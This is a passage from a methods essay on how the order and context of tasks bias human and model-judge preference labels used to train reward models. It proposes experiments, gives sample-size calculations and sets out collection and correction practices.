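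In the later turns of PRISM conversations, people compared two responses from the same model. Chen and colleagues tried to predict these choices from features such as length and relevance, using the importance people had given them in the first turn. Their predictions were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Something else must have decided most of the close choices, possibly a real difference in quality that the features did not capture.

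When two responses in HelpSteer2-Preference had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time, so equal scores on a five-point scale are not enough to establish that a pair is neutral. Researchers would need to know how people choose between the two responses when they have not just seen anything likely to influence the choice.

The comparison with Mozzhukhin's face is also limited because his face was neutral, whereas two responses can be close in quality even when each has a distinct character. A warm answer and a blunt one can be equally good, and raters may easily see what each is like. Context could then easily change which one they choose without changing how they interpret either. Bland responses are therefore better for testing whether context changes interpretation, and pairs close in quality are better for testing whether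 it changes the preference label.

### Why inconsistency is not evidence of a Kuleshov effect

People often changed their minds in the repeat studies, but this doesn't establish that what they had just seen was partly responsible, because none of the studies tested whether judgments differ systematically depending on the preceding output.

When a rater judges the same pair twice, making the same choice isn't evidence against a context effect, because each response appears beside the same alternative both times. If that alternative made a response look evasive the first time, it will probably do so again, and the repeated choice will look like a stable preference.

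Repeat rates also change little when context affects a rater's choices. In the earlier example, a rater chooses *A* 80% of the time, so two choices match 68% of the time. Suppose the preceding task raises the log-odds of choosing *A* by 0.4 half of the time and lowers them by 0.4 the other half. The rater then chooses *A* about 86% of the time after one kind of task and 73% after the other, which would be a large effect of context. But if the preceding task varies at random, the expected match rate falls only from 68.0% to 67.1%. The 75 comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are too few to detect that difference.

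## How to test for a Kuleshov effect in raters

A direct test would show raters the same response after different outputs and compare their judgments of it. The design proposed here borrows from experiments in which people judged photographs, faces or ringtones one after another, but it also asks about intent, which those experiments did not.

The closest precedent is Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), *Sequential effects in preference decision*. Twelve people rated 150 artistic photographs, and the researchers picked 30 that were liked, 30 that were disliked and 30 in between. Sixteen other people then rated each in-between photograph twice, once just after a liked photograph and once just after a disliked one. Their ratings were about 0.14 standard deviations higher after a liked photograph. In a second experiment, with faces, the gap was about 0.23. Both shifts were towards the preceding item,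 even though two photographs are easy to compare. This makes contrast, a shift away from the preceding item, less certain in a rater's queue, though groups of 16 give only rough estimates.

### The responses and what comes before them

The target responses should be neutral in tone and middling in quality, so that a rater's opinion can move either way. Researchers could write several hundred short replies to everyday questions and have a separate group judge each one, shown only with its prompt. This group has to be fairly large. Szaszkó and Loebus had seven people check their 18 neutral faces, and later had to drop two of the faces.

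Ratings of model responses also vary a lot. People rated responses from 1 to 100 in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026). The spread of the text ratings implies a margin of error of about 19 points for an average from seven people and 11 points for an average from 20. The ratings averaged about 70, so a middling response scores near 70, not 50.

A reply can also have a neutral average because half the group found it kind and half found it cold. Chang and colleagues favoured photographs on which people agreed, and replies that most people rate as neutral are the best match for a blank face. Ratings of replies that divide people may be easier to influence, so researchers could include a second set of these replies and analyse it separately.

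Before each target response, the rater sees a warm output, a neutral one, a hostile or manipulative one, or none. These outputs answer other users' questions, so they contain nothing that ought to affect the judgment of the target. Each tone should include both good and poor answers. For example, a hostile output might insult the user and then give correct tax advice. If every hostile output were also useless, researchers couldn't tell whether raters scored the next response higher because it seemed kinder or because it seemed more useful. Researchers also need dozens of outputs in each tone, because a result from one hostile text might be due to a quirk of that text.

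Only the first item in a session has nothing before it. For later items, the "none" condition can only be a pause, and the rater may still be thinking about the previous trial. A short unrelated task between trials would reduce this problem in all four conditions.

The instructions tell half the raters that the preceding output and the target come from the same assistant, and the other half that they come from different ones. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (Kramer, Jones and Sharma, 2013) describes an experiment in which people judged one gymnast after another. Their judgments showed assimilation when they believed the gymnasts shared a nationality and contrast when they believed the nationalities differed. Telling raters that two outputs come from different assistants might likewise change assimilation to contrast. Each pair of outputs needs new assistant names, or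 a hostile output early on would give one assistant a bad reputation for the rest of the session.

Half the raters in each of these groups also score the preceding output, and half only read it. The previous item and the rater's score for it can have opposite effects, so a study that measured only the combined effect could miss both. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, asked women to rate the attractiveness of a series of faces, and analysed data from 25 of them. They predicted each rating from how attractive other people found the current and previous faces, and from the woman's own previous rating. Ratings moved towards her previous rating (a coefficient of 0.21) and away from the previous face's attractiveness (−0.11).

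In another experiment, Chang and colleagues had people look for a red dot on the first photograph instead of rating it, so they had no previous rating to repeat. The in-between photographs still scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher after liked ones, though the result only just reached statistical significance. A test with text would need a similar task, such as watching for place names, so that raters read the first output without grading it.

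### What to ask the raters

After reading the target, the rater scores how warm or cold the assistant seems towards the user, which measures valence. The rater then picks the assistant's main intent from a fixed list, such as helping the user, avoiding blame, ending the conversation, pressuring the user, or "none". Without "none", a rater who saw no particular intent would have to make one up, and might well base it on the preceding output. Even then, researchers need the neutral condition as a baseline, because the Vienna students sometimes named an emotion after neutral photographs too.

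The rater also scores the target's quality from 1 to 100, then chooses between the target and a rival response. Each target always has the same rival, which pretest raters chose about half the time. The two should appear side by side, with their positions randomised, because when Broukhim and colleagues showed responses one after the other, people rated the second more favourably.

The preceding output may affect how raters judge the rival response as well as the target, but the same is true when they give ordinary preference labels, so the test is realistic in this respect. A more serious problem is that asking raters about intent may influence the choice they make next, so a separate group should make only the choice.

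### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the results that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Expected result | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation of meaning | Raters attribute the preceding output's intent to the target more often | Stronger with the same assistant, and present when raters only read the preceding output |
| Contrast in quality | Quality scores fall after good answers and rise after poor ones, whatever their tone | Stronger with different assistants, with no change in intent |
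| Scale use | Scores stay close to the previous score | Absent when raters only read the preceding output |
| Fatigue | Answers change over the session by the same amount after every kind of output | Compare the same targets early and late |
| Guessing the purpose | Answers match the tone of the preceding output | Stronger among raters who guess the hypothesis or have been told it |

A change in valence alone would not establish a Kuleshov effect, because it might only reflect the rater's mood. It would be more telling if raters chose "pressuring the user" more often after reading a manipulative output but not after reading a merely rude one. This result would be most convincing among raters who had only read the preceding output, because those who had also chosen its intent from the same list might repeat their last answer.

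To separate out the effect of how raters use the scale, researchers can have them give an unrelated score first. Huang and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Pegors and colleagues in which people alternately rated how dark a person's hair was and how attractive a face was. Attractiveness ratings moved towards the preceding hair rating, which should have been irrelevant. Similarly, some raters of model outputs could score one output for reading difficulty and the next for quality. If the quality score moves towards the difficulty score, at least some of the effect comes from how they use the scale.

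Fatigue is probably a minor problem in a short session. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, raters took 27 minutes on average to judge 20 pairs of text responses, and their ratings did not drift. The raters did get faster, which could mean either practice or less careful reading. For a much longer task, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes limiting each session to 60 evaluations and using a balanced Latin square, a set of orders that puts each condition in each position equally often. Such orders would spread any remaining fatigue about equally across all four kinds of context.

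Researchers should ask raters at the end what they thought the study was about. Chang and colleagues did this, and nobody guessed correctly. Mullennix and colleagues did not ask, and they acknowledge that some participants may have thought the photographs were connected. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that telling experienced online participants the hypothesis did not detectably change their behaviour. But frequent insults are easy to notice, so this experiment should still include its own group of raters who are told the hypothesis.

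### How many judgments the test needs

The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no effect, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size (80% power). If every judgment is independent, the number needed in each arm, meaning each condition in the comparison, is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is Cohen's *d*, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For *d* = 0.5, the answer is about 63 judgments per arm. For *d* = 0.08, the effect of negative compared with neutral photographs in Vienna, it is about 2,450. On the 100-point scale that Broukhim and colleagues used, a *d* of 0.08 would be about 2 points.

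Comparing warm outputs directly with hostile ones takes fewer judgments. The gap between them in Vienna was about 0.13, and detecting a gap of that size would require about 930 judgments per arm. But the neutral condition is still necessary to find out which of the two causes the shift.

The formula above needs the value of *d* for individual judgments, so published values can be misleading because many are calculated from averages. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) analyses a word-recognition experiment in which a hint sped people up by 16 milliseconds. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations for individual responses but 0.87 when each person's responses to 420 words were averaged first.

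For choices, the number depends on the two percentages, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 50% to 53% in how often raters choose a response, a Bradley–Terry lift of 0.12, takes about 4,350 choices per arm. Detecting a lift of 0.4 takes about 385. When Chang and colleagues asked people whether they liked each photograph, 51% of answers were positive after a liked photograph and 49% after a disliked one. Detecting a difference that small would take about 9,800 choices per arm.

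Judgments by the same person are not independent, because a lenient rater gives high scores throughout. To correct for this, researchers multiply the number of judgments by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of judgments per rater and *ρ* is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. With 20 judgments per rater and *ρ* = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The 2,450 judgments become about 4,780, from 239 raters per arm.

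A *ρ* of 0.05 is probably too low for quality scores. For 30 of the prompts that Broukhim and colleagues used, differences between raters accounted for about 24% of the variation in text ratings. With *ρ* = 0.24, the multiplier is 5.56, and each arm needs about 13,600 judgments from 681 raters. Choices between two responses should be less affected, because a lenient rater is lenient towards both.

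### Varying the context within each rater

Most of the extra judgments become unnecessary if each rater judges some targets after warm outputs and others after hostile ones. A rater's leniency then raises both averages equally and cancels out of the difference. Researchers multiply the number of judgments by 1 − *ρ* instead of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The table shows the total number of raters needed to compare two kinds of context when *d* is 0.08 and each rater makes 20 judgments.

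| Design | *ρ* = 0.05 | *ρ* = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater sees one kind of context | 478 | 1,362 |
| Each rater sees both kinds | 233 | 186 |

At the $12 an hour Broukhim and colleagues paid, with 27-minute sessions, wages for the designs in the last column would be about $7,400 and $1,000. If the 20 judgments cover all four kinds of context, only ten bear on any one comparison, and the design with 186 raters would need about 370.

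If each rater sees every kind of context, the contexts may interfere with one another. A rater who has seen three hostile outputs may find every later response civil, including those that follow a warm output, which would shrink the difference between the conditions. The rater is also more likely to guess the purpose of the study.

A reasonable compromise is to vary the tone within raters, and to vary the authorship label and the scoring of the preceding output between raters. Researchers could also compare only the first pair in each session, before any interference is possible. With 800 raters, 200 in each context, this could detect a *d* of about 0.28. Each rater should see a given target only once, because people may remember the text and repeat their earlier judgment. Across raters, each target should appear equally often after each kind of output.

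### The analysis

A mixed-effects model estimates the average effect of context while allowing for differences between raters and between targets. To compare hostile with neutral contexts, write *Y*ᵢⱼ for rater *i*'s score for target *j*, and let *C*ᵢⱼ be 1 after a hostile output and 0 after a neutral one. The model is

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_{ij} + u_i + v_j + (s_i + t_j)\,C_{ij} + \text{error}$$

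The average effect of context is β₁. The terms *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ account for differences in how lenient raters are and how good targets are, while *s*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ allow context to affect some raters and some targets more than others. Another term should account for differences between the preceding outputs. For choices, the same sum predicts the log odds of picking the target.

Brysbaert and Stevens warn that variation between targets can leave an experiment underpowered however many people take part. Suppose the average effect is 0.08 standard deviations but varies between targets with a standard deviation of 0.2. With fewer than about 50 targets, no number of raters would give 80% power, because the result would depend too much on which targets the researchers happened to pick. With 200 targets, and an effect that varied as much between raters as between targets, the study would need about 310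 raters instead of the 186 in the table.

These formulas give only a first estimate. In *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021) recommend simulation instead, because mixed-effects models have no workable general formula for power. Researchers would run a pilot, use its results to generate thousands of artificial datasets, and count how often the planned analysis detects the effect.

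Researchers should also register the planned comparisons before collecting data. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive, so one comparison should be the main one. That would be whether raters attribute hostile or manipulative intent to the target response more often after a hostile or manipulative output than after a neutral one. The second comparison could be how often raters choose the target over its rival.

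Testing whether the authorship label matters may take a much larger sample than the main valence comparison. The same sample is large enough if hostile outputs lower the target's valence by 0.08 standard deviations when labeled as the same assistant's and raise it by 0.08 when labeled as a different assistant's. If they lower it by 0.08 under the first label and have no effect under the second, researchers need four times as many judgments.

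### How to read a null result

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that the effect is negligible or that the experiment was too small. To tell these apart, researchers have to decide in advance on the smallest effect worth acting on. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends this, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) suggests asking what result would change practice. A developer might decide, for example, that a shift of less than 3 percentage points in choices doesn't justify redesigning the rating queue.

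The researchers then test whether the data rule out a shift of 3 points or more in either direction. The data rule out such a shift at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and 3.

| Estimated shift in choices | 90% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −1.2 to 2.2 | Negligible |
| 0.5 points | −3.2 to 4.2 | Inconclusive |
| 1.2 points | 0.4 to 2.0 | Real, but too small to act on |

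If the true shift is zero, the study needs about 4,760 independent choices per arm to have an 80% chance of reaching the first of these conclusions. That is slightly more than the 4,350 needed to detect a shift of 3 points.

A null result is informative only if the raters noticed the context. They should be able to recognise the hostile outputs as hostile and remember which assistant wrote them. Researchers should also check whether the effect varied between raters or targets, because assimilation in some and contrast in others could cancel out. Even if raters' choices barely shift, the context may still change the motives they attribute to the target.

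## How to collect preference data so that order does little harm

A team that needs preference data now doesn't have to wait for the experiment proposed above, because several precautions make sense whether or not raters show a Kuleshov effect. The two most useful take almost no extra work: randomizing which side each response appears on, and giving each rater the comparisons in a separate random order.

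### Sides within a comparison

If a team always shows its new model's response second, and raters slightly favour second responses, the new model will look better than it is. The team can prevent this by randomising the order for each comparison, or by counterbalancing it so that each model's response comes second exactly half the time.

Tossing a coin to decide the order is enough for 10,000 comparisons, because the new model will usually come second between 4,900 and 5,100 times. With only 20 comparisons, there is about a 12% chance that one of the models will come second at least 14 times. Counterbalancing is therefore better when the team plans to report results for a small group of comparisons, such as those in one language.

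Neither method removes the position effect from a single label. Raters who lean slightly towards the second response will still choose it a little too often when the two are equally good. Over many pairs these errors cancel out, but they add noise. To cancel them within each pair, the team would have to label it in both orders, at twice the cost.

### The rater's queue

According to Mathur and colleagues, crowdsourcing teams normally shuffle a batch of tasks once and then give it to several raters in the same order. They recommend giving each rater a separate random order, which stops raters from sharing carryover errors. They did not test this, but the statistical argument for it is sound, and it requires only software that assigns tasks to each person individually.

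Raters may agree less when each sees a different order. Gailit and colleagues gave each annotator a separate random order, and they suggest that the different contexts partly explain why the annotators' scores differed. A small fall in agreement after a team switches from shared to separate orders therefore does not necessarily mean that the raters are worse.

Separate orders also don't reduce the average influence to zero. If a fifth of the tasks in a queue are distressing, about a fifth of the comparisons will follow a distressing one in any random order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express the average shift as *fδ*, where *f* is the share of labels that people give in an altered state and *δ* is the change that state causes in the probability of choosing a response. With illustrative values of 20% for *f* and 15 percentage points for *δ*, the average probability shifts by 3 points, however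 many raters the team hires. A separate queue for distressing tasks would protect the other labels, but it would concentrate the distress on fewer people.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and similar tasks may also make similar errors. In another illustration from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and give one label each. If the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Recruiting through several vendors should help, although nobody has measured this correlation for preference data.

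### Balanced orders for small studies

Random order is less reliable when a small group of raters compares a few conditions. Suppose 20 people each score one response from each of four assistants, *A* to *D*, in random order. Each of the 12 possible ordered pairs, such as *B* straight after *A*, will occur five times on average, but at least one will probably occur no more than twice.

The simplest Latin square for four conditions, with each condition once in every position, is *ABCD*, *BCDA*, *CDAB*, *DABC*. It handles carryover badly because *B* comes right after *A* in three of the four orders, and *A* never comes right after *B* or *C*. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, described how to construct orders that avoid this problem. The table shows one such set for four conditions.

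| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C | AB, BD, DC |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | BC, CA, AD |
| 3 | C | D | B | A | CD, DB, BA |
| 4 | D | A | C | B | DA, AC, CB |

The last column contains each of the 12 sequences exactly once, so each condition follows every other condition once. The next four raters use the same orders, and 20 raters use the set five times. A reply to Shuanghe (2025) on a statistics forum lists this square as one of six valid ones for four conditions. The design needs one order per condition if the number of conditions is even and two if it is odd, so five conditions need ten orders. R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* describes a free function that generates these designs.

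The weakness of these orders is that no condition follows itself. Suppose *D* is a hostile assistant and raters score whatever comes next 0.4 points higher. *A*, *B* and *C* each follow *D* in one order out of four, so their averages rise by 0.1. *D*'s average doesn't rise, so *D* looks 0.1 points worse than it should compared with the others. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* remedies this by repeating the last condition in each order. The orders become *ABDCC*, *BCADD*, *CDBAA* and *DACBB*, and all four averages rise by 0.08. This makes the session longer, and each rater sees one condition twice.

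Balancing the order doesn't help when one set of instructions has a lasting effect and the other doesn't. In *The influence of error detection and error significance*, people did a task with and without evaluating their own accuracy. They always did the version without self-evaluation first, because the researchers expected people to keep evaluating themselves once they had started. Similarly, raters asked to explain their choices may keep looking for reasons after the team stops asking. The team should test each set of instructions on a separate group of raters.

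Ordinary preference collection rarely needs counterbalancing. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, a guide to a type of memory experiment, suggests that with more than about 100 participants, random assignment will probably balance the conditions just as well. If 10,000 comparisons of four equally common types were shown in random order, each type would follow every type, including itself, about 625 times, give or take 50.

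### What raters see on the screen

There is less evidence on screen design. Researchers have tested how the order and layout of questions affect people's answers, but not for preferences between model responses. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came before one about offensive language, but 39.3% when it came after. Splitting the task over two screens also changed the labels. If a reward model will learn only from the overall preference, it seems sensible to ask for that preference first, so that answers about friendliness or accuracy don't influence it.

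Showing one response at a time removes the competing response from the screen, but it makes the previous response the obvious standard of comparison. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a procedure in which raters first score each response separately on criteria such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the responses side by side. A team can then spot responses that won despite lower scores. This procedure takes longer, though, and the scores could anchor the final choice. Its effect on order bias is unknown.

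Other changes are reasonable guesses:

- **Unrelated tasks between similar ones.** A coding question between two requests for emotional advice should make the two pieces of advice harder to compare. The only support is a hint from the headline study, where other ratings may have interrupted any carryover. Switching topics may also slow raters down.
- **A notice that the responses come from different systems.** This might stop raters from treating one evasive answer as evidence about the next. But if raters behave like the people who judged gymnasts, it would replace assimilation with contrast. The notice also has to be true.
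- **Shorter sessions.** These should reduce fatigue but could increase carryover, which was strongest at the start of a batch of translations. If raters have to relearn the scale each time, five sessions of 20 tasks could be worse than one of 100. A few practice comparisons at the start, with the labels thrown away, might help.

The case for allowing ties is somewhat better. When raters with no preference have to choose, the position of the responses or the previous task may determine their choice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people can say they don't know, so it may help to offer "no opinion" as well as "equally good". Training can count a tie as half a win for each response. Asking how strong the preference is also helps to identify close pairs, where context is most likely to change the label. However, allowing ties gives a team fewer clear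 winners for its money, and nobody appears to have tested whether it reduces order effects in human preference labels.

### Training raters to fit the formula

A more ambitious approach is to change how raters judge so that their choices fit the formula used in training. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple game instead of chat responses. People learned how a delivery vehicle gains and loses points on a grid, then chose between pairs of short paths.

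The researchers tried to move these choices towards one of two rules. Under the partial-return rule, people prefer the path that collects more points. Under the regret rule, they prefer the path with the better decisions, even if it has collected fewer points so far.

Displaying either the partial return or the regret beside each path moved people's choices towards the rule based on that number, with about 40 people in each group. Training people to calculate the number also worked, with ten people in each group. When people trained on one game and then judged another, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game had tired people.

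Changing only the question had weaker effects, with nine people in each group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly towards partial return, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no reliable effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to encourage a third rule reliably moved people only towards regret, so a new question can change labels in a way its designers did not intend.

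These interventions usually helped the algorithm learn a reward function that led to good play, though training people in partial return made the results worse. One objection is that the researchers were shaping the preferences they claimed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not what people valued. That is plausible in a game where everyone has learned the same scoring rules, but tactful advice has no such rules. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct a preference only when someone asks for it. For example, people may choose *A* over *B* but give *B* the higher rating. In such cases, people may have no settled preference that the interface could leave unchanged.

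Any question influences the answer to some extent, so the objection can't rule out every intervention, but it matters what the intervention changes. Training raters to disregard the previous task would make their choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula better by removing the influence of something the user never saw. Training them to reward immediate outcomes over good decisions changes what counts as a good response, and a team that does this should publish its instructions with the data. Even training raters to disregard the previous task needs testing, because people who try to correct for an influence sometimes overcorrect.

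### Records and repeated items

A team can't check for order effects later unless it saves the order. For each label, it should keep at least the following.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Which response came first or second | Estimating the position effect |
| Place in the session and previous task | Estimating carryover |
| Start and finish times | Finding breaks, fatigue and rushed answers |
| A code for the rater | Separating leniency from carryover |
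| Version of the instructions and screen | Explaining sudden changes in the labels |

The record of the previous task should include everything the rater saw, even the response they rejected. It should also cover work on other projects, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that workers may move between safety labelling and preference ranking. A rater could come to a question about holiday plans straight from an hour of violent material. Identifying raters by a code instead of a name gives them some privacy, although the records will still show how fast each person works.

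The team should also include repeats, showing the same rater a pair again on a later day with the sides swapped. In the translation batches that Mathur and colleagues analysed, 30 of every 100 items were for quality control, and ten of those 30 were repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set of repeats is informative, but they do not say how many a team needs.

Suppose a team wants one label for each of 10,000 pairs and repeats 5% of them. At the pay and pace of the raters in the study by Broukhim and colleagues, each judgment costs about 27 cents, which gives the following budget.

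| Item | Judgments | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgments | 10,000 | 225 | $2,700 |
| Repeats with sides swapped | 500 | 11 | $135 |
| Total | 10,500 | 236 | $2,835 |

The repeats show how often raters change individual choices. If they do so in 30% of the repeats, the margin of error on that figure is about 4 percentage points. The repeats are less useful for measuring the average position effect, because the 10,000 first judgments already measure it to within about 1 point, provided the sides were assigned at random and the judgments are roughly independent.

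Raters could also change their choice because of ordinary inconsistency rather than the swap. To separate the two, the team could swap the sides in 250 repeats and keep them the same in the other 250. But the difference between the two rates of change would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the team would detect only a large effect. Some repeats should also follow a different kind of task from the one that came before the first judgment, or the team will learn little about carryover.

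Five repeats per rater are too few to identify bad raters. If 100 raters each judge five pairs twice, and every rater has a 30% chance of changing their choice on each repeat, about 16 of them will change three or more choices. Dismissing those 16 would be a mistake, because they are no less reliable than the others.

### Replacing raters with model judges

Model judges avoid some of these problems. If a developer sends each comparison as a fresh request, the judge has no previous task to influence it, and it doesn't get tired. But the order of the two responses can affect it far more than it seems to affect people.

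In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four model judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. The judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when the article came last. The test was hard because the summaries were very similar and nearly equal in length.

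Adding only a tie option made judgments less consistent between orders in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout, partly because a judge could now call a tie in one order and pick a winner in the other. Zarei and colleagues found that when judges assessed separate criteria, having them write an analysis before deciding and also letting them call a tie reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. However, these judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and called a tie both times in more than half, so a developer using this method would have few clear preferences to train on.

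Position effects vary widely between models, so developers need to test the judge they plan to use for them. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), model judges ranked five responses at a time, and a response's chance of coming top ranged only from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its place in the list. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one reward model scored 75.8 on a benchmark with the responses in one order and 29.6 in another.

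It's usually cheap to ask a model for its verdict in both orders, and this makes it possible to separate content from position. Write *s*(*A*, *B*) for how strongly the judge favours the first response when *A* comes first and *B* second. Then

$$\text{content} = \frac{s(A,B) - s(B,A)}{2}, \qquad \text{order} = \frac{s(A,B) + s(B,A)}{2}$$

If *s*(*A*, *B*) is 2.0 and *s*(*B*, *A*) is 0.6, the judge favours whichever response comes first. The content part is 0.7 in favour of *A*, and the order part is 1.3. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) applied this calculation to a model that had learned to prefer the first reply, and found that the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. The content part alone matched the human preference for 64.7% of pairs. Randomising the order would have balanced the order effect across pairs but left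 it in each score.

Repeating a request is a separate check, which shows how consistent a model's verdicts are. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare each pair 50 times, with the order randomised. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

But a judge that almost always makes the same choice when a test is repeated can still be easy to influence. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested three models released in 2026 that return choices and scores without written reasoning. One of them, Perplexity Decider, changed its choice between two humorous texts in only 0.08% of exact repeats. They then added an invented claim that 80% of readers preferred one of the texts.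 When they switched the claim to the other text, the model changed its choice for 40.4% of pairs.

Invented opinions attributed to a previous judge also moved the scores. Across the three models and three tasks, scores on a 100-point scale were 0.8 to 19.1 points higher after a favourable opinion than after an unfavourable one. The effects on choices between two texts were smaller. A developer who includes earlier verdicts in a request could therefore reintroduce the carryover that fresh requests avoid.

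Even a perfectly consistent model judge may disagree with people. With no added claims, the three models agreed with the human preference on 62% to 79% of pairs, depending on the model and the task. Model judges are therefore better suited to labelling many pairs, with a fresh request for each order, than to replacing people. A developer needs a smaller set of human labels to check them against, collected with random sides and separate queues so that a judge doesn't score higher for matching the raters' order effects.

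## How to find and correct order effects in existing data, and what they do to a trained model

Many developers train on preference data that other people collected, often without random sides or separate queues. They can still look for order effects if the collectors kept the right records. They can also work out which effects are likely to reach a trained model, because label errors mostly cancel out only under some conditions.

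### What the records allow

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preference dataset usually contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response for each comparison. If the collector saved nothing else, an auditor can't tell which response the rater saw first, however large the dataset is. If the collector also saved which side each response appeared on, the auditor can estimate the position effect. Estimating carryover requires the other records recommended earlier for new data. It also helps to know which model wrote each response, because one model may have gained from usually appearing on the favoured side.

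Timestamps are of limited use without rater codes, because two labels recorded a second apart may come from different people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for coarser signs in such data, such as labels that drift as sensitive prompts become more common, or that jump when the developer changes the instructions, the model or the vendor. A jump is evidence that something changed, but it may not show what, because a new vendor may bring new raters, new training and a new queue at once.

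An auditor can also have new raters label 1,000 of the old pairs, with the sides randomized, to measure the position effect. The share of choices that go to the first response will have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The effect may differ between the new raters and the old ones, and measuring it can't correct the old labels, because the auditor still doesn't know which side each response was on.

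### Adding side and context to the Bradley–Terry model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the standard Bradley–Terry model, including that preferences are independent across pairs, and notes that such assumptions often fail in practice. If the records are good enough, an auditor can test for two of these failures by adding a term for each response's side and a term for the preceding task:

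$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

$$u = r(x,A) - r(x,B) + s\,z + k\,h\,(b_A - b_B)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r*(*x*, *A*), *r*(*x*, *B*) | Scores of the two responses to prompt *x* |
| *z* | 1 if *A* came first, −1 if *A* came second |
| *s* | Advantage of coming first (negative if raters favour the second response) |
| *h* | Tone of the preceding output: 1 if hostile, 0 if neutral, −1 if warm |
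| *b*ᴀ, *b*ʙ | Bluntness of each response, from 0 to 1 |
| *k* | Extra lift that a blunt response gets after a hostile output |

The preceding output's tone appears only multiplied by the difference in bluntness, because any boost that both responses share cancels out. A positive *k* would indicate contrast, with blunt answers looking more civil after something hostile, and a negative *k* would indicate assimilation. An auditor could replace bluntness with any feature that context might make more or less attractive.

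To see what the side term does, suppose *A* truly leads *B* by 0.4, the advantage of coming first is 0.3, and the preceding task has no effect. The table shows what the standard model, which has no side term, would estimate from a very large number of labels.

| Arrangement | Share choosing *A* | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| *A* always first | 66.8% | 0.70 |
| *A* always second | 52.5% | 0.10 |
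| Each side half the time | 59.7% | 0.39 |

Balancing the sides brings the estimate close to the true lead, but slightly below it, because averaging the two percentages is not the same as averaging the two leads. Including the side term removes this error. The true lead is half the sum of 0.70 and 0.10, which is 0.40, and the side effect is half their difference, which is 0.30.

The error from balancing alone grows with the position effect. If the advantage of coming first were 2.0, as it might be for a badly biased model judge, balancing the sides would give an estimate of only 0.17. For human raters, whose position effects appear to be small, balancing is nearly as good as the full correction.

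If *A* always came first, the side term can't separate the side effect from *A*'s true lead. A true lead of 0.4 with a side effect of 0.3 produces the same labels as a true lead of 0.7 with no side effect. The auditor would need to estimate the side effect from other comparisons by similar raters.

The context term works the same way. Suppose *A* and *B* are equally good, *A* is blunt and *B* isn't, and *k* has an illustrative value of 0.12. Raters will then choose *A* 53% of the time after a hostile output and 47% of the time after a warm one.

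As in the lag regression, the score for the preceding output should come from other raters, because otherwise one rater's bad mood could look like carryover. The rater's own previous preference label is a poor substitute, since it records only which response the rater preferred, not whether both were very bad. If nobody else scored the output, a language model could classify its tone.

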